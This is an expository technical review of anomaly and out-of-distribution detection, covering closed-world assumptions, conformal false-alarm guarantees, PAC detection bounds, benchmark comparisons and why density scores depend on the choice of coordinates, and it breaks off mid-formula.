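# Closed-World Assumptions in Anomaly Detection: What a Detector Can Claim Near and Far from Its Training Data

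## What a detector is given, and what a closed world assumes

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a cracked part on an assembly line or a fraudulent payment. There is often no useful collection of anomalies to learn from, because defects are rare and next year's fraud may not resemble this year's. The detector therefore learns from normal examples alone and has to flag inputs that differ from them. How much we can claim about such a detector depends on what we assume about the inputs it has not seen. The claim has to cover every possible input unless we assume that new inputs lie close to the normal examples, in which case it can be narrower.

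Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes the BugID project. Biologists judge the health of a freshwater stream by the insects and other small invertebrates that live in it. BugID photographed netted specimens and trained a classifier to sort them into 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency, with an accuracy of about 90%. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up small rocks, leaves and trash. The classifier gives each of these one of its 54 labels. In 2011, a simple estimate was that the project mistook 20% of specimens from the 54 classes for something else, and wrongly placed 20% of everything else in those classes. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable until someone deals with this problem.

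The normal examples here are the photographs of the 54 classes. The training distribution is the probability distribution they come from, which is roughly the whole process of netting, selecting and photographing, together with how often it produces each kind of picture. An anomaly is an input that comes from another source and that the detector should flag.

Dietterich too defines anomalies by the process that generates them. An older definition is based on appearance. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the field's interest back to a 1969 description of samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the others, and they object that it doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much counts as marked. The same input can be an anomaly under one definition but not the other. *A Unifying Review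 of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates this with a distribution of cats, where a dog is an anomaly but a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is only an outlier, an improbable product of the normal source. Flagging the LaPerm is therefore a false alarm, however odd it looks. Conversely, an insect from outside the 54 classes may look just like one from inside them, and failing to flag it is a miss. Much of the difficulty of anomaly detection arises because the detector has only the input's appearance to go on.

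### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector gives each input a score, a number that is higher the more anomalous the input appears. One simple score is the distance to the nearest training example. Another starts from the density of the training distribution, meaning the probability per unit of volume at a point. Given an estimate P of that density, the score of an input x is its surprisal,

A(x) = −log P(x),

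which is large where normal examples are sparse. Dietterich works through a case with two measurements per input. He draws 100 points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred at (2, 2), in which the two measurements tend to rise and fall together, and fits a Gaussian to them. The fitted centre has a surprisal of 2.2. The point (3, −2), where the first measurement is above average and the second far below it, has a surprisal of 9.6.

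The support of a distribution is the region where it can produce inputs. A Gaussian's support is the entire plane, so even (3, −2) could be a normal example, and the score can only rank it as unlikely. Both kinds of score also depend on the representation, meaning the coordinates or learned features in which the detector receives an input. Salehi and colleagues point out that an image can be close to the other images when compared pixel by pixel but far from them in a neural network's features. Stretching the coordinates also changes the density.

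To turn scores into decisions, an operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score passes it. Suppose that a test on 1,000 normal examples and 100 anomalies gives these counts:

| Score | Normal examples | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 20 |
| Middle | 80 | 30 |
| High | 20 | 50 |

With the threshold between the middle and high bands, the detector flags 20 of the 1,000 normal examples and 50 of the 100 anomalies. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal examples that it flags, is 2%. Its detection rate, the share of anomalies that it flags, is 50%, so its miss rate is also 50%. Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. In this test, where one input in eleven is an anomaly, the lower threshold produces 100 false alarms and 80 detections. Anomalies are much rarer in most applications,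 so at the same rates false alarms would outnumber detections by a larger ratio.

The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal example, with a tie counting as half. In the table, an anomaly in the high band outranks 98% of the normal examples and ties with the other 2%, which is worth 0.99. An anomaly in the middle band is worth 0.94 by the same reckoning, and one in the low band 0.45. Weighting these by the number of anomalies in each band gives

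0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.867,

an AUROC of about 87%, where guessing would give 50%.

Anyone comparing papers has to check which class counts as "positive". Dietterich treats anomalies as positive and regards the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of them as the figure most relevant to safety. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats normal inputs as positive, so its "false-positive rate at 95% true positives" is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when 95% of normal inputs pass. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but these two rates generally differ. An operator can set a threshold for a given false-alarm rate from normal examples alone, but setting one that catches 95% of anomalies requires some knowledge of how anomalies score.

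A detector's AUROC also depends on the anomalies used to test it. Dietterich reports results for CSI, a method that trains a network partly to recognise altered copies of the same image. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, as the normal data, CSI reaches an AUROC of 96.5% against photographs of house numbers and 90.5% against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined the common practice of holding out one class of a dataset to serve as the anomaly. They found that scores can fall to chance or even invert, so that anomalies look more normal than normal examples do, when the held-out class overlaps the normal ones in the representation. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 30% into 70%, but the right direction can depend on the anomaly class, which the operator does not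 know in advance.

### Three meanings of "closed world"

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from work on databases. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is about systems that answer questions by deduction from stored facts. An airline's database, for example, lists only the flights that exist. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a user concludes that it does not. The closed-world assumption makes this inference a rule, which treats as false any elementary positive statement that the database does not prove. Under the open-world assumption, the truth of such a statement remains unknown.

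In one of his examples there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a and b teach student B. Who does not teach B? Under the open-world assumption the question has no answer, since nothing on record rules out c or d. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d. Reiter was explicit that this presumes total knowledge of the domain. It can also produce outright contradiction. If a database contains only the statement "a or b has property P", it proves neither half, so the rule declares both halves false, against the one thing on record. (He showed that this cannot happen in a large class of databases whose clauses each make at most one positive assertion.)

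The direct counterpart of Reiter's rule in detection is that whatever fails to match the normal examples is an anomaly. This rule classifies every case, but it is sound only if the examples cover everything normal. A training set of cats that includes no LaPerms, for example, doesn't cover all normal cats.

Machine-learning papers mostly use the term differently. Yang and colleagues define the closed-world assumption as the assumption that test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. Salehi and colleagues call this the closed-set assumption. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes it as assuming that a model already covers every situation it will face, and warns that such a model may force a novel input into a known class, as happened to BugID's leaves and rocks. Taken literally, the assumption rules out the anomalies that a detector is meant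 to find.

A third meaning allows anomalies but restricts where they may lie. The task is near-distribution detection if the anomalies lie close to the training distribution, and open-world detection if they may come from any distribution. By some stated measure of closeness, a near anomaly closely resembles normal examples and a far anomaly hardly resembles them at all. For BugID, an insect species outside the 54 classes would be near and a leaf would be far on any sensible measure. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) uses "near-distribution" in this sense and reports that the methods then available lost up to 20% of their performance when the differences between normal and anomalous images were subtle. Assuming that anomalies are near therefore narrows the range a detector has to catch, but those that remain may be the hard ones.

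Calling this restricted task "closed" uses the term more narrowly than most of the literature does. Most surveys, including those by Yang and colleagues and Salehi and colleagues, place all anomaly detection in the open world, even for near anomalies. Dietterich's lectures put calibrated probabilities under "closed world" and anomaly detection under "open world".

Yang and colleagues come closest to supporting the third meaning when they remark that the open world of anomaly detection is usually "not completely" open. In their example, a detector of things that are not hotdogs receives only realistic photographs, on the assumption that nobody will submit a sketch. A defect detector monitors one assembly line making one product. This support is partial, because restricting inputs to photographs limits the setting but does little to limit their distance from the training data. A photograph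 of a cat is allowed, for example, though a cat looks nothing like a hotdog. Yang and colleagues themselves add that "not-hotdog" still covers a large unknown space.

Benchmarks distinguish near from far anomalies by the choice of dataset. According to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), near sets contain unseen classes that are similar in meaning to the normal ones, as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10, while far sets differ substantially in content or domain, as handwritten digits do. This convention is workable, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for "near".

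### Kinds of shift and the names of the tasks

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two broad ways. Yang and colleagues write the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and category labels Y. In a semantic shift, the categories change, so P(Y) differs and P(X) changes with it, as when a new insect species turns up in the net. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but the categories stay the same, as when a familiar species appears under a new lamp.

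Whether a detector should flag a covariate shift depends on the application. An image classifier should normally still identify the species under new lighting. A medical classifier might do better to reject any scan that deviates from its training data. In factory inspection, a scratch on a part is a covariate shift under this taxonomy, because the part is still the same kind of thing, but the scratch is what the inspector is looking for.

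Yang and colleagues use these distinctions to sort out several tasks with confusingly similar names, and a set of handwritten digits serves to illustrate most of them. Anomaly detection treats the normal data as a single whole and comes in a sensory form, for covariate shift, and a semantic form, for new categories. Training on one digit and flagging the other nine is the semantic form. Novelty detection is the same problem, except that its users tend to welcome the new items as material for learning; it may also take several digits as normal, say six, and flag the remaining four. Open-set recognition requires the system to name the six known digits correctly as well. Out-of-distribution detection shares that double duty, and its benchmarks usually take the anomalies from a different dataset altogether. Dietterich thinks such tests easier, because whole collections of images differ in their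 overall statistics, and less realistic too: a system that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. (Outlier detection, a fifth task, looks for odd items in a collection that is all available at once.)

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use them interchangeably, but it reserves "novelty" for a new region of a normal distribution that changes over time, such as a new breed of horse. Salehi and colleagues distinguish the tasks by their training data, which may contain a few anomalies in anomaly detection but should contain none in novelty detection. By that criterion, a detector trained only on normal examples does novelty detection, even if its developers call it an anomaly detector.

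Large pretrained models have unsettled the definitions further. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work built on CLIP, a model that links images to text. CLIP's pretraining is so broad that "outside the training distribution" no longer identifies the inputs a user wants rejected. Researchers therefore count an image as out of distribution when it belongs to none of the classes the user has named. Miyai, Yang and colleagues also found that open-set recognition had merged into the harder versions of out-of-distribution detection, and that research on one-class semantic detection had slowed, partly because scores on its usual benchmarks had reached about 99%. They suggest that finer-grained datasets could revive that research.

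### Two claims about a detector

Suppose a seller offers a factory a detector that caught 95% of the defects in the seller's tests. The seller might claim that it flags whatever does not belong. A more careful seller would claim that it flags departures of a stated kind and size, such as scratches above a certain length, on this part, under this camera. If anomalies come from a distribution Q and the threshold is t, the detection rate is Q(A(x) > t), the probability that an input from Q scores above t. The first claim means that this probability is high for every Q other than the training distribution, while the second means that it is high for every Q in a stated set.

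The first claim is false if the detector misses any kind of anomaly, including one that nobody has thought of yet, and the seller's 95% applies only to the defects in the test. A tester can check the second claim by sampling from the stated set, but the claim assumes that future anomalies will belong to that set. Evidence that the detector catches scratches does not help the factory when the anomaly is a wrong part. The false-alarm rate is the same under both claims because it depends only on the normal examples and the threshold, so the two sellers disagree only about detection.

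## What normal examples can guarantee about false alarms and missed anomalies

An operator can learn from normal examples how normal inputs score, but not how anomalies score. Normal examples can therefore support a guarantee about false alarms, under one condition, but a general guarantee about missed anomalies requires an added assumption or another kind of data.

### Calibrating the false-alarm rate

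Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known upper limit. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, and Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the usual version. For a limit of 5%, it can go like this:

1. Set aside 99 normal examples and train the detector on the others.
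2. Score the 99 with the finished detector.
3. Score the new input, and let k be the number of the 99 that score at least as high.
4. Compute p = (k + 1)/100, and flag the input if p is at most 0.05.

The detector flags the input when k is 4 or less, meaning the input is among the five most anomalous of the 100. p is a p-value, so a small p means that a normal input would rarely rank so high.

Suppose the new input is normal. If it arose in the same way as the other 99, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so its chance of ranking in the top five is exactly 5%. This result relies on exchangeability, which means that every order in which the 100 inputs might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

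The argument also assumes that no two scores are equal. In step 3, a tie counts against flagging, so ties can only lower the false-alarm rate. For example, a detector that gives every input the same score produces p = 1 each time and never flags anything.

Step 1 is essential because a detector has usually adapted to its training examples. If the score is the distance to the nearest training example, for instance, every training example scores zero. Without this step, a new normal input would score higher than nearly all of them, and the detector would flag almost everything. The 99 held-out examples are as new to the detector as the input, so their scores are comparable with the input's.

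The guarantee holds even for a bad detector. One that assigns random scores has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but it also catches only 5% of anomalies. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the quality of the score affects how much the detector finds, but not whether the guarantee is valid. A buyer therefore can't infer from an advertised false-alarm rate, even a calibrated one, how well the detector catches anomalies.

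The number of held-out examples limits how strict the threshold can be. With 99 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999, because with fewer the rule never flags anything.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs, but an operator has only one calibration set. If its 99 examples happen to score low, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will flag too many normal inputs until the operator changes it.

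Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to give the exact distribution of the actual false-alarm rate from n calibration examples at level α. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 examples and a level of 5%, this is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about one in forty gives a rate above 10%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

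Ordinary p-values are valid on average over calibration sets, but an operator may want p-values that are valid for most individual sets. Bates and colleagues construct these by raising the ordinary p-values by an amount that depends on how often the guarantee is allowed to fail. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% allowance for failure, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer examples and may miss anomalies it would otherwise have flagged.

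The guarantee also averages over kinds of normal input. If LaPerms make up 1% of the cats in the training distribution, a detector can flag every LaPerm, a false-alarm rate of 100% for that breed, and still keep its overall rate at 5%.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee fails when new normal inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. In the BugID stream survey, a new lamp in the photography room could raise the scores of familiar insects. The detector would then flag more than 5% of them, and nothing in the old calibration set would reveal the increase.

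Sequential data are a common source of trouble. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that readings close together in time or space tend to resemble one another, so their order or position carries information. A pump that runs hot today may also run hot tomorrow, so false alarms can come in clusters even if their long-run share is right.

Several extensions loosen the exchangeability condition. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) sets the threshold from weighted calibration scores, so the threshold can adapt as a signal shifts. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues proved that the ordinary split method still works for many non-exchangeable processes, though with a weaker guarantee. These results help with gradual change and dependence between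 readings, but they can't guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate under an arbitrary change, which could give every normal input a high score.

When the inputs are exchangeable and there are no ties, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an uneven spread is evidence that something has changed. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change in the data can leave the p-values evenly spread, even when the score uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. The false-alarm rate then still looks perfect, so it doesn't reveal the change either.

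### Why no test works against every anomaly

Every detector that evaluates one input at a time has this kind of blind spot. For any fixed-threshold test that flags some normal inputs, a source could draw from the training distribution and submit only the inputs that pass. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the source's distribution differs from the training distribution because it lacks the inputs that make up that 5%, but the test flags none of its output. A fraudster who has a copy of the detector and submits only ordinary-looking payments that pass it would come close to being such a source.

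Lowering the threshold would catch some of these inputs, but no threshold guarantees detection better than chance. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) use a different construction to prove that for any score, including one computed from exact knowledge of the training distribution, some anomaly distributions make the detection rate equal the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is then 50%, which is chance level.

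Their proof groups inputs by score. Within a group, it moves probability from some inputs to others without changing the group's total. The new distribution over inputs has exactly the same distribution of scores as the old one, so a test that uses only the score flags inputs from both at the same rate. The construction needs groups that contain more than one possible input, as is normal when a single number summarises a whole image. If every input had a unique score, the simpler argument about discarded inputs would still show that the test can fail at any given threshold.

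Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two independent Gaussian measurements that have mean zero and equal variance. The surprisal of a point then depends only on its distance from the centre. To make anomalies, they draw normal points and flip the sign of the second measurement whenever the two signs differ. Every anomaly therefore has two measurements with the same sign, whereas only half of normal points do. But flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so anomalies have the same distribution of surprisals as normal points, and the detector does no better than guessing.

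A rule that flags points whose signs agree would do better here, catching every one of these anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 50%. But it would miss other anomalies, such as those from a source whose points always have opposite signs. If the anomalies have a known density q, the best score is the ratio q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the training distribution. Computing this ratio requires knowing q, and a score that is ideal for one q loses detection power against another.

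The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that damaging anomalies actually have the distributions it constructs, and many detectors catch most of the anomalies their operators meet. The theorem also applies only to judgements about single inputs. An operator who saw a hundred of the sign-flipped points together would notice the pattern, because the probability that a hundred normal points would all have matching signs is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem does rule out the claim that a detector flags whatever does not belong. A guarantee about detection needs some restriction on the anomalies, and theorems on learnability examine which restrictions are enough.

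The theorem leaves open the case where anomalies fall only outside the support of the training distribution, because both constructions place anomalies where normal inputs also occur. In that case, a test that flags everything outside the support and nothing inside it raises no false alarms and misses no anomalies. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact density would achieve this, since it is zero for every anomaly and positive for every normal input. If the supports of the normal and anomalous distributions overlap, no test is free of error.

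They think it is plausible that normal data and anomalies have separate supports in familiar benchmarks. Nobody expects the distribution behind CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to produce a house number, however many images are drawn from it. But they concede that nobody can test this assumption. It also doesn't hold for every distribution, since the support of a Gaussian on the plane is the whole plane and no anomaly can lie outside it. A real detector has only an estimate of the density, and they attribute the failures of density models on images to errors in such estimates.

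### Adding unlabelled data from deployment

Information about the anomalies can also come from unlabelled data collected where the detector will work. For example, a netted sample from a stream contains some insects outside BugID's 54 classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show how to use such a sample to guarantee a detection rate. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", means that the result is within a stated margin with a stated probability.) The insect survey motivated the paper, which Dietterich co-wrote.

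The method uses a clean set of normal examples and an unlabelled set from deployment in which a share α of the inputs are anomalies. Let F₀(x), Fₐ(x) and Fₘ(x) be the shares of normal examples, anomalies and deployment inputs that score x or less. The deployment set is a mixture of the other two, so

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x),

and therefore

Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)] / α.

The operator can measure F₀ and Fₘ, so given α, the formula yields the distribution of anomaly scores without anyone having to identify an anomaly. Suppose that α is 10%, and that 95% of the clean examples but only 87% of the deployment inputs score below some threshold. Then Fₐ is (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.15, so the threshold misses 15% of anomalies. To reach a chosen detection rate, the algorithm computes this estimate at every observed score and takes the highest threshold with an acceptable estimated miss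 rate, because higher thresholds produce fewer false alarms.

Dividing by α magnifies sampling error. If the measured 87% should have been 88%, the true miss rate is 25%, so an error of one percentage point has become an error of ten. This is why the required sample grows so fast as anomalies become rarer. Let q be the miss rate at which the algorithm aims, ε an extra margin for sampling error, and δ the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection rate is at least 1 − q − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each of the two sets contains more than

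½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. Setting q, ε and δ to 5% gives a guaranteed detection rate of 90%. For that, the formula asks for about 315,000 examples in each set if 10% of deployment inputs are anomalies, about 35 million if 1% are, and about 3.5 billion if 0.1% are.

In practice the method needs much less data than the theorem's figures suggest, though it still has difficulty when anomalies are rare. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated inputs with nine measurements, where anomalies had unusual values in three or four of them. With 10% anomalies and 10,000 examples in each set, thresholds meant to catch 98% of anomalies caught 97.5% on average. With 1% anomalies, the average was 93% for sets of 10,000 and 71% for sets of 100.

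The guarantee also depends on three assumptions. First, the anomalies must come from one stable distribution, so that those in the deployment sample represent those that arrive later, although their share of the inputs may change. This assumption is reasonable for a stream survey, but Liu and colleagues say that it does not suit adversaries, who can switch to something new once the threshold is fixed. Second, the operator must know α or an upper bound on it. Third, if the operator has only a bound, the detector must be "admissible", meaning that at every threshold it flags at least as large a share of the deployment inputs as of the clean ones.

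The upper bound on α has to come from outside the two data sets. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a mixture with 10% anomalies fits the scores, so does one with 20%, in which half of the anomalies score like normal inputs. Many methods for estimating α therefore look for the smallest value that fits, but the guarantee needs a value that is not too small. The paper found that several estimators gave usable results on benchmark data, though such estimates are weaker than a proven upper bound. An ecologist who knows the streams may be able to supply a better bound.

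An operator can always ensure that the bound on α holds by setting it high, but a higher bound causes more false alarms. A bound of 100% is certainly true, but it makes the algorithm flag 95% of all deployment inputs to catch 95% of the anomalies. Small overestimates can also add many false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by up to one percentage point in experiments on six standard data sets, the detection rate rose by at most 4.7 points, while the false-alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points.

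The method fixes the detection rate but sets no limit on false alarms. Across those data sets, with α known and a target detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the data and on α. Zhang and colleagues construct anomalies that score exactly like normal inputs. The algorithm can still guarantee to catch 95% of them, but only by flagging 95% of the normal inputs as well. The false-alarm rate thus depends on the quality of the score, as the detection rate does under conformal calibration, which fixes the false-alarm rate instead.

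### How many flags are correct

People who have to investigate flags care about a further quantity, the share of flags that turn out to be anomalies. It can be very low even when both error rates look respectable. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and that the detector catches 80% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 anomalies, of which the detector flags 80. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, or 4,995. The share of correct flags is

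80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%,

so an investigator would work through about 63 flags for each anomaly found.

For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. Conformal calibration can achieve that with about 1,250 held-out normal examples. But the stricter threshold will usually catch fewer anomalies, and normal examples can't show how many fewer. Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms when inputs arrive quickly. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a rate of 0.1% for a system that takes a reading every ten seconds, which means roughly one false alarm every three hours.

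Computing the 1.6% required the share of anomalies and the detection rate, neither of which comes from normal examples. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the share of false flags without knowing either. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times a target, such as 20%, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false flags stays within the target, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Like the basic guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets.

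Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on Shuttle, a public data set, with a target of 20% false flags. In their run, 18% of the flags were false, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. But Shuttle is an easy case. Liu and colleagues found that the same type of detector separates the scores of Shuttle's normal and anomalous examples well.

Rare anomalies are much harder for the procedure to flag. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with a single anomaly and the same 20% target, the anomaly will generally need a p-value of 0.0002 or less. That requires at least 4,999 calibration examples, and with exactly that many, the anomaly must outscore all of them. If the procedure flags nothing, its share of false flags counts as zero, so a detector that misses every anomaly can still meet the guarantee.

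## Why the space outside the training distribution is hard to analyse

Measuring how many anomalies a detector misses requires testing it on anomalies. This works for any kind of anomaly that the tester can sample, but no collection can represent everything that open-world detection has to cover. Low density under the training distribution doesn't reliably define an anomaly, so theory can't fill the gap that way. The density of continuous data depends on the coordinates, and density models trained on photographs have assigned higher density to some obvious anomalies than to the photographs themselves.

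### The number of possible images

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. At 8 bits, each number can take 256 values, so the number of possible images is

256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸.

A test set of 10,000 anomalies contains about one in 10⁷³⁹⁴ of them.

That tiny fraction would not matter if all anomalies came from one fixed distribution. We could then estimate the detector's detection rate to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000 anomalies, however many images are possible. But an open-world claim covers every distribution, and we cannot infer the detection rate on one from a sample of another unless some assumption connects them.

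Images drawn uniformly from the whole space make poor test data because almost all of them are coloured static, and a detector can catch static every time but still miss anomalous photographs. Even the images close to a single photograph are too numerous to test one by one. If each of the photograph's 3,072 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² ≈ 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, which a person could hardly tell apart.

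### How verdicts changed with more varied tests

Researchers used to evaluate many detectors with two datasets, one normal and one anomalous, and some methods used examples from the anomalous dataset for tuning. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) added a third dataset in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. A method could use the first anomalous dataset to set its threshold or other parameters, but they scored it on anomalies from the third dataset. They repeated this for 308 combinations of datasets, weighting normal and anomalous inputs equally so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

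The change most affected an ordinary classifier trained to separate the first two datasets. It was almost perfect on those two but averaged 68% accuracy on the third, because it had learned what distinguished one set of anomalies. The best method on larger images was ODIN, which slightly alters the input and rescales a classifier's confidence before applying a threshold. Its average accuracy was still below 80%.

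Image size was only part of the difficulty. Most methods were much less accurate with CIFAR-100 as the normal data than with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have the same number of images, all of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 100 categories instead of ten. Shafaei and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the greater diversity of the normal images.

A detector's record on several familiar datasets can also be misleading. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a false-alarm rate of 5%. One was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features in a trained classifier are from those of the nearest normal class. It missed 7% to 11% of the anomalies in three standard image sets and none of the random static, but it missed 76.5% of 1,000 new photographs from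 the internet.

How hard an anomaly is to detect depends on the detector as well as the anomaly. One detector that had trained on extra outliers missed only 14% of the new photographs, a smaller share than it missed in any of the three standard sets. When Song and colleagues replaced the underlying classifier with another standard design, a detector called Outlier Exposure went from missing no Gaussian static to missing 99.5% of it.

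These detectors are old, but a later, broader test found the same inconsistency. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the normal data and assembled twelve sets of anomalies of five kinds. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors built on the same image classifier. The baseline uses only the classifier's highest class probability, ViM also uses the classifier's internal features, and the ensemble combines the scores of eight methods.

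| Anomalies | Baseline | ViM | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | 90.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Images altered to fool a classifier | 58.5% | 56.9% | 82.7% |
| Computer-generated images | 64.8% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| Blur, noise, snow or glare | 78.6% | 79.8% | 92.8% |
| Two known categories in one picture | 71.9% | 68.5% | 73.3% |

ViM is the best of the three on new categories, the kind of anomaly most of this research targets, but it does worse than the simple baseline on three of the other four kinds. The ensemble models how the eight scores vary together on normal images, so it can flag an unusual combination even when no single score is extreme. It needs no anomalies for training and is much more consistent, though it still does poorly on images with two known categories.

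Even when detectors do well on new categories, they may be responding to other differences from the normal data, such as lighting or style, which usually accompany new categories in a dataset. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a dataset that keeps such differences small and found that recent detectors offered little benefit on it. The detectors responded more to these other differences, known as covariate shift, than to new categories.

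Some detectors do well on varied tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors trained on CIFAR-10 kept high AUROCs against butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped CIFAR images and CIFAR images altered to fool a classifier, although the scores did not distinguish these kinds of anomaly from one another. These results may not extend to other kinds of anomaly, just as the Mahalanobis detector's success on three image sets did not extend to the internet photographs.

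### Density depends on the coordinates

A theoretical argument could cover anomalies that nobody has tested, but Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the most familiar one is flawed. The argument is that anomalies are improbable, so a detector with a perfect estimate of the training density should flag the points where that density is lowest.

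Suppose a machine cuts square bars whose widths x lie between 0 and 1 centimetre with density 2x, so wide bars are more common than narrow ones. One inspector records the width, a second records the cross-sectional area x², and a third records x⁴, which is proportional to the bar's stiffness. Any of these numbers determines the other two, so all three inspectors have the same information.

The change-of-variables formula converts one density into another. For an increasing function z = f(x), it is

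p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / f′(x).

Where f stretches an interval, the same probability covers more length and the density falls. For z = x², the new density is 2x/2x = 1, which is uniform. For z = x⁴, it is 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²). Here are the results for two bars:

| Width x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The first inspector finds the narrow bar more anomalous, the third finds the wide bar more anomalous, and the second cannot rank them. If the first and third each flag the 5% of bars with the lowest density, the first flags those narrower than about 0.22 centimetres and the third flags those wider than about 0.97. Both have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, so we can't use calibration to decide which is right.

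The same problem arises in several dimensions, where the formula divides by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f expands a small volume around the point.

Le Lan and Dinh propose a principle that rules out such disagreements. With unlimited data and model capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. They argue that being an anomaly is a property of the object, and an invertible change keeps all the information about it. They compare this to classification, where a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat in any file format. A good representation can help a classifier learn from limited data, but the advantage should vanish with unlimited labelled data. Density thresholds violate the principle because the points that fall below the threshold depend on the coordinates, even when the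 density model is perfect. Unlike a classifier, the detector has no labels to correct a bad choice of coordinates.

Their first proposition shows how far the disagreement can go. Take a density that is positive throughout a convex region, and any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Then there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates in which the density at every point equals s(x). The construction changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with

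∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt,

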